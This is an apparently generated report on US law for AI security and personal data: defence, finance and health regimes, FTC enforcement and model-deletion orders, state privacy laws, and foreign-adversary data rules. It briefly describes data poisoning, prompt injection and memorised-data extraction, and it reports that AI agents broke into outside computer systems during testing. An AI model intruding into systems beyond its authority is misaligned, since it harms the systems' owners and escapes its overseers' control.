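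The framework must still build on existing documents, including NIST's SP 800 series and CMMC. Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and to tailor the requirements to each contractor's role. A company that only hosts a model would have different duties from the one that trained it.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The law firm adds that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise. The scheme that section 1513 is supposed to extend is also now under review. Section 1513 gives contractors no new duties until the department changes its regulation or its contracts.

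A neighbouring provision, section 1512, requires the department itself to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, as GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* explains. It also orders a review of how the department secures its AI, including gaps in current practice and commercial tools that monitor a system while it runs. The findings were due to Congress by 31 August 2026, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

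### Finance

New York's Department of Financial Services has explained how its existing cybersecurity rule, Part 500, applies to AI. The rule binds companies licensed under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. Its influence reaches well beyond the state because many large financial companies do business in New York. On 16 October 2024 the department sent the companies it licenses a letter about AI, which imposed no requirements beyond the existing rule, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *NYDFS Issues Industry Letter on Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

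The letter names four risks, two of which come from attackers who use AI. Criminals can use it for social engineering, such as imitating an executive's voice to get an employee to send money, and to find weaknesses and write malicious code faster. The other two come from a company's own use of AI. An AI product may need large amounts of customer data, which gives thieves more to steal, and the company comes to depend on suppliers whose security may be poor.

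For each risk, the letter points to a duty in Part 500. Companies must assess their risks at least once a year and whenever a change in their business or technology materially affects those risks. The assessment should cover their own AI systems and those of their suppliers. Part 500 also requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. The letter advises against using a voice or video call as that proof, because AI can fake both. Companies must also monitor their systems. If they let staff use tools such as ChatGPT, they should consider watching for unusual queries that suggest an attempt to extract customer data, and blocking queries that would send such data to a public service.

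The department had already acknowledged AI risks when it answered public comments on an amendment to Part 500, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2024), advised companies to pay attention to the letter even though it created no new rules. If an examiner finds that a company never considered the risks of its chatbot, the examiner can now cite the letter in which the department told companies to do so.

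A company's chief executive and head of security must certify each year that the company materially complied with Part 500, or admit that it did not. The department examines companies and can fine them. PayPal, for example, agreed to pay $2 million in January 2025 over security failings that exposed customers' social security numbers. That case did not involve AI, but a leak through an AI assistant could break the same rule.

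The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers, payday lenders and car dealers that arrange loans. They must keep a written security programme, put a qualified person in charge, encrypt customer information, choose suppliers that can protect it, and adjust the programme when their operations change materially. A tax preparer that starts sending clients' returns to an AI service therefore has to check the service's security, require safeguards in the contract and reassess the supplier periodically. Businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some requirements, including the written risk assessment. The commission can order a business to improve but generally can't fine it for a first violation.

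Banks must follow security guidelines that their own federal regulators issued in 2001. The guidelines require a bank to assess threats to customer information, oversee its service providers and adjust its security programme as technology changes. The regulators can examine many of a bank's technology suppliers directly, a power that the Federal Trade Commission's rule does not provide. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in May 2025 that financial regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations.

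Banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of bad decisions based on faulty or misused models. Following it can reveal problems that a security review would miss, such as a fraud filter that no longer recognises a common trick. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told community banks that they could decide how often and how thoroughly to validate their models based on their own risks. The quality of these checks therefore depends more on how well each bank understands its models.

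### Health

The HIPAA Security Rule binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data for them. They must carry out an "accurate and thorough" analysis of the risks to electronic patient records and reduce those risks to a reasonable level. A clinic that uses an AI tool to write up consultations must include the tool in this analysis. If the tool's supplier handles patient data for the clinic, it must sign a contract to protect that data, and the Security Rule also binds the supplier directly.

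The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rule through its Office for Civil Rights. In the worst cases, penalties can exceed $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision. The office has recently focused on organisations that never did a proper risk analysis. In October 2024, an Oklahoma ambulance service agreed to pay $90,000 in the first settlement under this initiative.

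Some of the rule's safeguards, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation can adopt an alternative, or in some cases nothing, if it documents why the safeguard would not be reasonable for it. In January 2025 the department proposed to remove most of this choice. Under the proposal, organisations would have to encrypt patient data, use multi-factor authentication, scan for weaknesses at least every six months and commission a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, at least once a year. They would also need an inventory of technology that could affect patient data. The department said it expects AI tools to appear in the inventory and the risk analysis, and that the rule already protects patient data that an organisation uses to train a model.

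A different law covers AI inside medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, show that it has processes to keep the device secure, and provide a list of the device's software components, known as a software bill of materials. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device that falls short. It can ask for this evidence before any patient is exposed, unlike HIPAA investigators, who usually act after a breach or complaint.

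The FDA has also been more specific than most regulators about attacks on AI. Its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI describes data poisoning, model theft, inputs designed to fool a model, and leaks of training data. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they deal with these threats where relevant. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a company that ignores it can expect questions from the FDA's reviewers.

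### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who is bound | What to do about an AI system | Who checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA and M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Authorise it before use; test it and assess its impact if high-impact | Agency officials, inspectors general, OMB | No fine; the agency may have to stop using it |
| FedRAMP | Cloud suppliers that want federal customers | Show that the service meets the required security level | FedRAMP and independent assessors | No authorisation, or loss of it |
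| DFARS clause and CMMC | Defence contractors with CUI | Apply SP 800-171 wherever the system handles CUI | Mainly the contractor while Phase II is suspended | Lost contracts; False Claims Act damages |
| Part 500 | Companies with New York financial licences | Include it in the risk assessment; control access and suppliers | The company, then state examiners | Fines and orders |
| Safeguards Rule | Financial businesses that are not banks | Adjust the security programme; oversee the supplier | The business; the Federal Trade Commission investigates | Orders; usually fines only for breaking one |
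| Bank security guidelines | Banks | Assess threats to customer data; oversee the supplier | Federal bank examiners | Orders and fines |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Health organisations and their data suppliers | Include it in the risk analysis; sign a contract with the supplier | The Office for Civil Rights | Fines and corrective plans |
| Section 524B | Makers of connected medical devices | Submit security plans and a list of software components | The FDA, before sale | No authorisation; later, possible recall or court action |

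### Are general duties enough?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue, as NIST does when it reuses its old controls, that AI systems have much in common with other software. The law firm A&O Shearman welcomed New York's letter for this reason in *Cyber and AI*. Regulators can also apply general duties quickly. New York published its letter less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, while CMMC took about six years to get from statute to contracts. A detailed AI rule that took that long would describe attacks on models that were no longer in use.

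In his 2026 memorandum, Vought criticises the old software attestations for putting compliance ahead of real investment in security. A long list of AI controls could have the same effect. A small clinic with one transcription tool does not need the same defences as an arms manufacturer.

The opposing worry is that a general duty works only if the organisation knows what to look for. A car dealer's security manager may know about stolen passwords but have never heard of indirect prompt injection. The dealer can ask the supplier how well its product resists such attacks, but even honest figures can mislead, because specialists can badly overrate their own defences, as the tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed. A dealer or clinic that relies on misleading figures will reach the wrong conclusion in a risk assessment that looks careful, and a regulator may then struggle to show that the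 company was unreasonable.

Better judgement would not close the second gap, which is that some rules protect only certain kinds of information. The Safeguards Rule protects customer information, HIPAA protects patient records and the DFARS clause protects CUI, but a poisoned model can do harm without exposing any of these. For example, an attacker could corrupt the public data used to train a contractor's image classifier so that it overlooks a certain kind of vehicle. The contractor could meet all 110 requirements of SP 800-171 and still deliver the corrupted model, because the training data were never CUI. FISMA and Part 500 are broader because they cover information systems as well as data, but they still rely on the organisation to anticipate the attack.

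Congress and the FDA have tried a middle course, keeping the general duty but naming the attacks that an organisation has to consider. This seems the better approach because it leaves a company free to choose its defences but makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen a poisoned dataset. It would also be easy to copy, since NIST's taxonomy already names the attacks. But an organisation can consider every attack on the list and still defend badly against them, so someone independent has to check the results, and the Defense Department suspended independent checks in July.

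## What does the law require when an AI system exposes personal data?

No federal law deals specifically with personal data exposed by an AI system. A company's duties depend mostly on what it promised its customers and which state they live in. Those duties also depend on how the data was exposed, because privacy laws are generally written for cases where someone stole a record or handed one over, and an AI system can reveal a person's details without either happening.

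### How personal data gets out

A language model learns by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, and it memorises some passages, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Other people can sometimes retrieve these details with ordinary prompts. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data included emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The experimenters prompted the model 5,000 times with an email header whose "From", "To" and "Subject" fields were blank. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails.

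The check was necessary because a model prompted with "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address, real or not, so counting everything in the right format would exaggerate the leak. Even the verified figure is a poor estimate of how often a current commercial chatbot reveals private information, since GPT-J-6B dates from 2021 and the Enron emails were already public.

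Attackers differ in how much they know beforehand. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) tests one attacker who has a piece of the training text and asks the model to continue it, and another who knows little more than the target's name. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews "canary" experiments, in which researchers plant made-up secrets in the training data. The more often a secret appears in the data, the more readily the model leaks it.

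Conversations can also leak through the service around a model, as in the ChatGPT bug of March 2023. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Users had pressed a "share" button, which created a web page that search engines could find.

An attacker can sometimes infer a fact that appears in none of the model's answers. For example, if a developer trained a model only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

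Employees can also expose personal data by pasting confidential records into outside tools. A letting agent who asks a public chatbot to summarise tenants' payslips sends the payslips to another company, which may store them or train on them, depending on its terms. Samsung restricted its staff's use of such tools in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT.

### Broken promises and unfair practices

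Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the nearest thing to a general federal privacy law. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and covers most businesses, though not banks. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so a person whose data leaked cannot sue under it.

A practice is deceptive if a company says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning that it could affect what people buy or do. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed.

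A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Suppose a company sells an AI diary, promises on its website that entries are confidential, and then trains its next model on them. The case for deception is strong, even if the company replies that no human read the entries and that "confidential" never ruled out training. The test is how a reasonable user would understand the word, and few people would write frankly in a diary if they thought a model might repeat their entries to a stranger. For the same reason, the promise is almost certainly material.

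Unfairness would be harder to prove. Users could not have avoided training they knew nothing about, but the commission may struggle to show a substantial injury if no entry has surfaced. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a strict view of the injury requirement. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) recounts the argument that a developer does not act unfairly just because other people might misuse its general tool. The commission set the order aside in 2025, after Ferguson became chairman.

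The commission has an older precedent for calling such training unfair without a leak. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. In February 2024 commission staff similarly warned AI companies about quietly rewriting their terms to allow training. A diary company that had clearly disclosed the training from the start would probably comply with Section 5. The letting agent might violate it if the agency had told tenants that it would not share their documents, even though the chatbot's owner had done nothing wrong.

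The FTC recently settled a case much like that of the diary. OkCupid, a dating service, told users that it would share their personal information only with certain kinds of business partner, or after giving users a chance to opt out. In a complaint of March 2026, the FTC alleged that OkCupid had nevertheless given an outside firm nearly three million users' photos, and their location and other data. The firm was Clarifai, an AI company, which used the photos to train facial recognition models, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai had no business relationship with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it. No contract limited what Clarifai could do with the photos.

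The settlement permanently bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Unlike many earlier privacy settlements, it does not require a compliance programme, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). The companies paid nothing because Section 5 does not allow fines for a first violation of this kind. The order came almost twelve years after OkCupid handed over the photos in 2014.

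The commission has more power when the data comes from children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and it allows fines. Disney, for example, agreed to pay $10 million over alleged violations. In 2025, the commission updated its rule under the act to require separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to others for training AI.

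### Ordering a company to delete a model

From 2019, the commission's toughest privacy settlements required companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least ten such orders, including these six.

| Company | Year announced | What the commission alleged | Models to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
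| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Took identifiable data from Facebook users after saying it would not | Any algorithms or equations derived from the data |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about when it used facial recognition | Models developed with users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent | Models developed with the children's data |
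| Edmodo | 2023 | Collected pupils' data without proper parental consent | Models developed with that data |
| Ring | 2023 | Let staff and contractors watch videos from inside customers' homes | Models developed with older recordings |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used facial recognition on shoppers without reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches | Models derived from the shoppers' images |

The reasoning is clearest in the Everalbum case. The company had told users that its app would recognise faces only if they switched the feature on, but for most of them it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum then used their photos to develop its own facial recognition technology. Deleting only the photos would have let it keep that technology. In a statement reproduced in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, Rohit Chopra, then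 a commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and that the commission had previously let companies in that position keep their algorithms.

Rite Aid's case went further, because the commission objected to how the pharmacy chain used the images and did not allege that it had collected them illegally. In one instance, the system matched a Black woman to an entry describing "a white lady with blonde hair". The order also made Rite Aid tell any outside company that had received the images to delete them and any models derived from them.

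Under these orders a company must find every model that it developed "in whole or in part" with the data, destroy it and confirm this to the commission. Removing the data from the model would be less drastic, but nobody has a dependable way to do that. During training, each example slightly changes a very large number of weights, and every later change builds on those before it, so a person's photo or email isn't stored in any one place in the model. The only sure method is to train the model again without the data, which for a large model can cost many millions of dollars. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. *Private Memorization Editing*, for instance, proposes altering a trained model so that it stops repeating personal details it has memorised. But a model that no longer repeats a detail in tests may still reveal traces of it when given a different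 prompt.

Destroying a small facial recognition model built on three million misused photos seems reasonable, but destroying a general-purpose model is much harder to justify when only a tiny fraction of its training data was unlawful. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that the remedy would often be disproportionate and suggests questions that courts and regulators should ask before using it. Lee adds that AI products often contain parts from several companies, so deletion can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong while barely affecting the one that did.

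The legal basis for these orders is also weaker than their number suggests. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, another former commissioner, based them on the commission's general authority to fit its remedies to the offence, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). But most of the orders come from settlements, and the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the commission can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not impose. A large AI developer facing the loss of its main model would have a strong reason to challenge the order in court.

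The present commission seems reluctant to order deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people see data and algorithm deletion as "the more extreme measures", although all options remain open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Hughes and Whitford note that neither the OkCupid nor the Disney settlement required deletion. Clarifai, which the commission had not accused of wrongdoing, told a member of Congress in April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos and the models trained on them. It did not say how long it had used the models.

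The commission has continued to issue orders that require companies to delete only data, not models. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete data it did not need, after a breach exposed the information of more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026)). Deleting data is a sensible remedy for ordinary databases, but it does not change a model that has already been trained on the data.

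### The commission's inquiries into chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. Its main concern was the effect on children, but it also asked how the companies process what users type and whether they use or share personal information from conversations. The commission used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of a violation. Commissioner Meador wrote at the time that the commission should not hesitate to act if later investigations showed that companies had broken the law.

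A more confrontational inquiry followed in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems during testing. On 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) relies on one unnamed source for their contents. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The commission also planned to make senior executives testify.

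The request for marketing material and privacy policies makes sense under the deception test, since investigators can compare a company's public statements with its own records. If a company resists such a demand, the commission can go to court to enforce it, as it did with OkCupid.

Ferguson sees no need for new AI legislation yet, and does not think an agent's independence excuses the company behind it. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that the commission could also hold AI developers to the voluntary commitments they made at the White House in September 2026. A company that publicly promises a safeguard and does not provide it may have deceived its customers, even if the promise was voluntary.

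### Where state law goes further

Every state requires businesses by law to tell people when certain personal information about them has leaked. There is no general federal equivalent. The FTC has rescinded a Biden-era policy that required health apps to warn users of breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. Deadlines vary by state, and California and New York now give businesses 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the people affected.

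These laws fit the theft of a database much better than the disclosure of personal data in a model's output. They typically apply when someone without authority obtains a person's name together with a listed item, such as a social security number, a driving licence number or a bank account number with its password. If a chatbot's bug reveals a conversation about a user's divorce, the company may have no duty to tell that user. The 374 Enron addresses would not require a notice in most states either, because an email address usually counts only when a password or security answer leaks with it. The laws also do not cover a model's correct inference about someone's health.

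General privacy laws apply more broadly. In *SECURE Data Act* (2026), the law firm Wiley counted 21 states with comprehensive privacy laws. These usually let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. California's act also covers inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone. Since January 2025 it has covered personal information in AI systems that can output it, so Californians can in principle ask a developer to delete their details from a model, which raises the technical problem described above. The act exempts much information that is already public.

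California also lets people sue after some breaches. If a business failed to take reasonable security measures and thieves obtained certain kinds of unencrypted data, each person affected can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving a loss. For a breach affecting a million Californians, the minimum award would total about $100 million, which is a stronger incentive to protect data than an FTC order with no fine.

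New California regulations add preventive duties. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have more time to comply with the main parts, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a business must have a yearly cybersecurity audit if its use of personal information poses a "significant risk" to consumers' security. This covers companies that either make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, or have revenue above about $26.6 million and handle data on 250,000 people or households, or sensitive data on 50,000 people. The auditor must be independent but can be an employee. Businesses with revenue over $100 million must certify their first audit by 1 April 2028, and smaller ones follow in 2029 and 2030.

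Under a separate rule, a business must assess privacy risks before it starts certain uses of personal information. These include training a facial recognition system, or a system that will make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The business must weigh the benefits against the risks to the people concerned. If this rule had been in force in 2014 and had applied to Clarifai, the company would have had to write down why it was training on strangers' dating photos before it did so.

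State attorneys general can also use their states' versions of Section 5. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). Those suits are mainly about safety, but the same laws apply to broken privacy promises.

In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC warned that a company that "alters or steers" a model's output to comply with some state AI laws risks deceiving consumers (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The proposed statement cannot override a state law, but it leaves companies worried that complying in Colorado could bring a federal investigation.

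### The argument over a federal privacy law

Federal statutes cover particular fields, including health, finance, children's data and transfers to foreign adversaries. Outside those fields, an American in one of the 29 states without a comprehensive privacy law depends largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act. AI makes this gap more serious because a company that promises little about privacy can collect a great deal of personal data and train on it, and people have no general federal right to find out or object.

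In April 2026, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act to fill this gap. It would apply to businesses that handle data on more than 200,000 consumers a year and have revenue of at least $25 million. The threshold falls to 100,000 consumers for businesses that earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling personal data, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026). The bill would let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Businesses would have to keep data secure and limit how much they collect, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026).

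Supporters of a federal privacy law mostly want one set of rules. Citizens Against Government Waste's *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation* (2026) describes the patchwork of state laws as complex and costly. A small firm with customers in many states has to work out which laws apply to it. A single law would also give people the same rights wherever they live.

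The main objection is that the bill would replace state laws, including stronger ones. Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, calls it a major step back from earlier federal proposals. Those proposals failed. One, a bipartisan bill, passed the same House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but never got a full House vote, partly because Californians feared losing protections they already had. Clark Hill's *Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) finds that the new bill mostly repeats rights that many states already grant and would have a larger effect on who makes the rules.

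For AI, the limit on collection probably matters more than the right to delete, because a model cannot repeat data that its developer never had. Most state laws let a company collect whatever it reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed. If the federal limit worked the same way, a developer could list AI training among its purposes and keep collecting data much as before. A federal minimum that let states add stricter rules would help people in the 29 states without weakening Californians' protections, but it would not give businesses the single standard they want.

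A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on 3 June 2026. At the end of August, LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee.

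## How do regulators keep Americans' data from foreign adversaries' AI?

Federal law does little to stop companies selling personal data inside the United States, but two measures limit its sale to foreign adversaries. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, a regulation at 28 CFR Part 202, covers sales, contracts, jobs and investments that would give certain countries access to large amounts of sensitive data. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA), a 2024 statute that the FTC enforces, covers data brokers, which sell information they did not collect directly from the people it describes. Both apply whatever the recipient plans to do with the data. AI was one of the Justice Department's reasons for its rule, and two of the rule's examples involve AI systems.

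### Why personal data is a security matter

In February 2024, President Biden issued Executive Order 14117, which directed the Justice Department to write the rule. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign countries during a declared emergency. President Trump kept the rule, which took effect in April 2025.

The main worry is that foreign intelligence services can buy sensitive data about Americans. The Department of Justice's final rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), describes how journalists got 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and used them to trace the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials, including where they lived and worked. In another investigation, WIRED found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel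 Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. A foreign intelligence service with the same data could look for an officer who often visits a casino or a clinic and try to blackmail them.

AI makes such data more useful because nobody has to read through billions of records. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for US leaders, predicted in 2020 that China would use AI and foreigners' personal data to automatically pick out targets for propaganda or censorship. Software can also match datasets to identify people whose names a seller has removed. For example, probably only one person could own a phone that spends every night at one house and every day at an air base.

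Adversaries can also use the data to build AI, according to the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page. The data may not need to identify anyone for this purpose, since a hospital's scans can train a diagnostic model without names. The published evidence shows what journalists could do with purchased data and what officials expect foreign governments to do, which is weaker than a documented case of a foreign service using such data. The department also drew on classified material, but says the public evidence is enough to justify the rule.

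Several commenters on the draft wanted an exception for Americans who agree to share their data. The department refused, because one person's choice to sell can create a risk for everyone else. It compared the rule to export controls, under which a company cannot decide whether an adversary may have sensitive technology. Consent therefore makes no difference under this rule, although it matters a great deal in privacy law.

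### Which buyers and which data

The rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons". A foreign company is a covered person if it is based in one of these countries, is organised under its laws, or is at least half owned by such countries or other covered persons. Foreign individuals are covered if they live mainly in a country of concern, or if they work abroad for its government or for a covered company. The attorney general can add anyone else who acts for such a country or is under its control.

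The rule classifies people more by location than by citizenship, so a Chinese citizen living in Ohio counts as a US person. A Chinese company's subsidiary also counts if it is organised only under US law, and it must therefore follow the rule even when it deals with its parent company.

For most data, the rule applies only above a certain volume. To measure that volume, a company has to count the Americans whose data it has made available to the same foreign party over the previous 12 months, across all their deals.

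| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "'omic" data, such as data on a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a social security number | 100,000 people |
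| A mixture of these | The lowest threshold for any kind in the mixture |

Data counts towards these totals even if the company has encrypted it or removed the names. Two kinds of government-related data have no minimum: location data for sensitive sites on an official list, and data that a seller markets as about current or recent government staff.

The thresholds are low partly because a small sample can reveal a lot about a large population. The department's example is Meta's advertising system, which can start with a list of 1,000 customers, only 100 of whom need to live in the same country, and find a million or more similar people.

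### Which deals are banned and which are restricted

The rule bans "data brokerage" with covered persons. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial transfer to a recipient that did not collect the data from the people it describes. An app developer that sells its own users' locations is engaged in data brokerage, even if it doesn't call itself a data broker. The rule also bans any covered deal that gives access to bulk genomic or other 'omic data, or to human samples that could yield such data.

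Three other kinds of deal are only restricted: hiring a supplier, hiring an employee and taking an investment. A US company may go ahead if it meets security requirements that CISA released in January 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ/CISA finalize new rules regarding data transfers to countries of concern*. Some requirements cover the company's general security. Others protect the data itself through some combination of collecting or showing less of it, encrypting it, using other privacy technology and denying access. They are meant to let the foreign party do its work without being able to see the data. The company must also check whom it is dealing with, commission an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years. The deal is illegal if the company uses different safeguards instead, even if it considers them just as good.

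These requirements are hard to meet when using an ordinary AI service. Suppose a chain of clinics pays a Chinese company's online AI service to summarise the notes of 12,000 patients. This is a restricted deal because the service is a supplier and there are more than 10,000 patients. But the service normally has to read the notes to summarise them, which the clinics are supposed to prevent.

If the clinics download a Chinese model and run it on their own computers, the rule does not apply because nobody in China gets access to the data, although separate bans may keep such models out of government. The rule also does not stop a patient from typing her symptoms into a Chinese chatbot, because the chatbot's owner collects the data directly from her. A popular app could gather the same information from millions of Americans, even though a broker is not allowed to sell it.

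Sales to other foreign buyers remain legal if the contract forbids the buyer to resell the data to a country of concern or a covered person, and the US seller reports any suspected breach of that ban within 14 days of learning of it. The rule has eleven exemptions, including ordinary banking and telephone services, some medical trials and work under federal grants. A company can also apply for a licence for a deal that the rule would otherwise forbid.

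### An example: a model trained on 50,000 health records

The rule addresses AI models directly. In one of its examples, the US subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. Licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give access to its training data, but this one can repeat that data when prompted, and the subsidiary knows or should know that customers could extract it. The sale is therefore illegal data brokerage. The rule also bans evasion. In its other example, a foreign-owned firm licenses an algorithm that a gambling company trained to spot impulsive users, in order to extract the users' details for its parent.

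Suppose a US company trains a medical chatbot on the records of 50,000 Americans and licenses it for $2 million to a firm in Singapore. A Chinese company owns 60 per cent of the firm, so the firm is a covered person. The training set is five times the threshold for health data, and removing the patients' names would not change that. The licence is illegal if the chatbot can reveal the records, as some models can, and the US company knew or should have known this. In that case, no security measures can make the licence legal.

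The company would face a civil penalty of up to $4 million, twice the value of the deal. For smaller deals the rule set the maximum at $368,136, which can rise with inflation. Someone who broke the rule wilfully could get up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

The example in the rule does not specify how much data the chatbot has to reveal for the licence to be illegal. Suppose the developer's tests recover the details of 600 patients. If the whole training set counts, the licence is illegal, because the set's 50,000 patients exceed the threshold of 10,000. If only recoverable records count, the licence may be legal, because the chatbot would have to reveal more than 20 per cent of the records to exceed the threshold. But if the 600 records included genomic data as well as health data, the threshold would fall to 100 people, or 0.2 per cent of the training set, and the licence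 would be illegal either way.

A cautious company would assume the stricter reading applies or ask the Department of Justice for an advisory opinion, which the rule allows for real deals but not hypothetical ones. Avoiding tests would be risky, because the rule also covers what a company should have known. In its guidance, the department expects companies to know what kinds of data they hold and how much (Department of Justice, 2025).

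Small changes to the facts can change which rules apply. If the Chinese company owned 40 per cent of the Singapore firm and no other covered person had a stake, the firm would normally not be a covered person, and the US company would need only the clause against resale. If the US company let anyone download the model for free, the ban on data brokerage would probably not apply, because it covers only deals that involve payment or something else of value. Yet a free download could expose the records to far more people than a licence to one firm would.

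### How the 2024 act differs

PADFAA prohibits data brokers from giving foreign adversaries access to Americans' "personally identifiable sensitive data", according to the FTC statement in MLex's *US FTC reminds data brokers of obligations to comply with PADFAA* (2026). Both PADFAA and the Justice Department's rule apply when a broker sells a large set of identifiable data to a buyer in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Each also covers some deals that the other does not.

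| | Data Security Program | PADFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Six | China, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Who must comply | US persons and companies in general | Data brokers |
| Foreign stake that brings a buyer under the law | 50 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Minimum amount of data | Usually 100 to 100,000 people | None |
| Data without names | Covered | Covered if someone could reasonably link it to a person |
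| Suppliers, employees and investors | Restricted | Largely outside the act |
| Seller's knowledge | The seller knew or should have known | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $368,136, or twice the value of the deal if higher | About $53,000 per violation |

In the medical chatbot example, the act could apply only if the US company had obtained the records from someone else, such as a group of hospitals, because a company that collected them directly from its own patients would not be a data broker. If the act did apply, the number of patients would not matter and a Chinese stake of 40 per cent would be enough. The Justice Department's rule includes an example on whether licensing a model counts as giving access to its training data, but the act is less clear.

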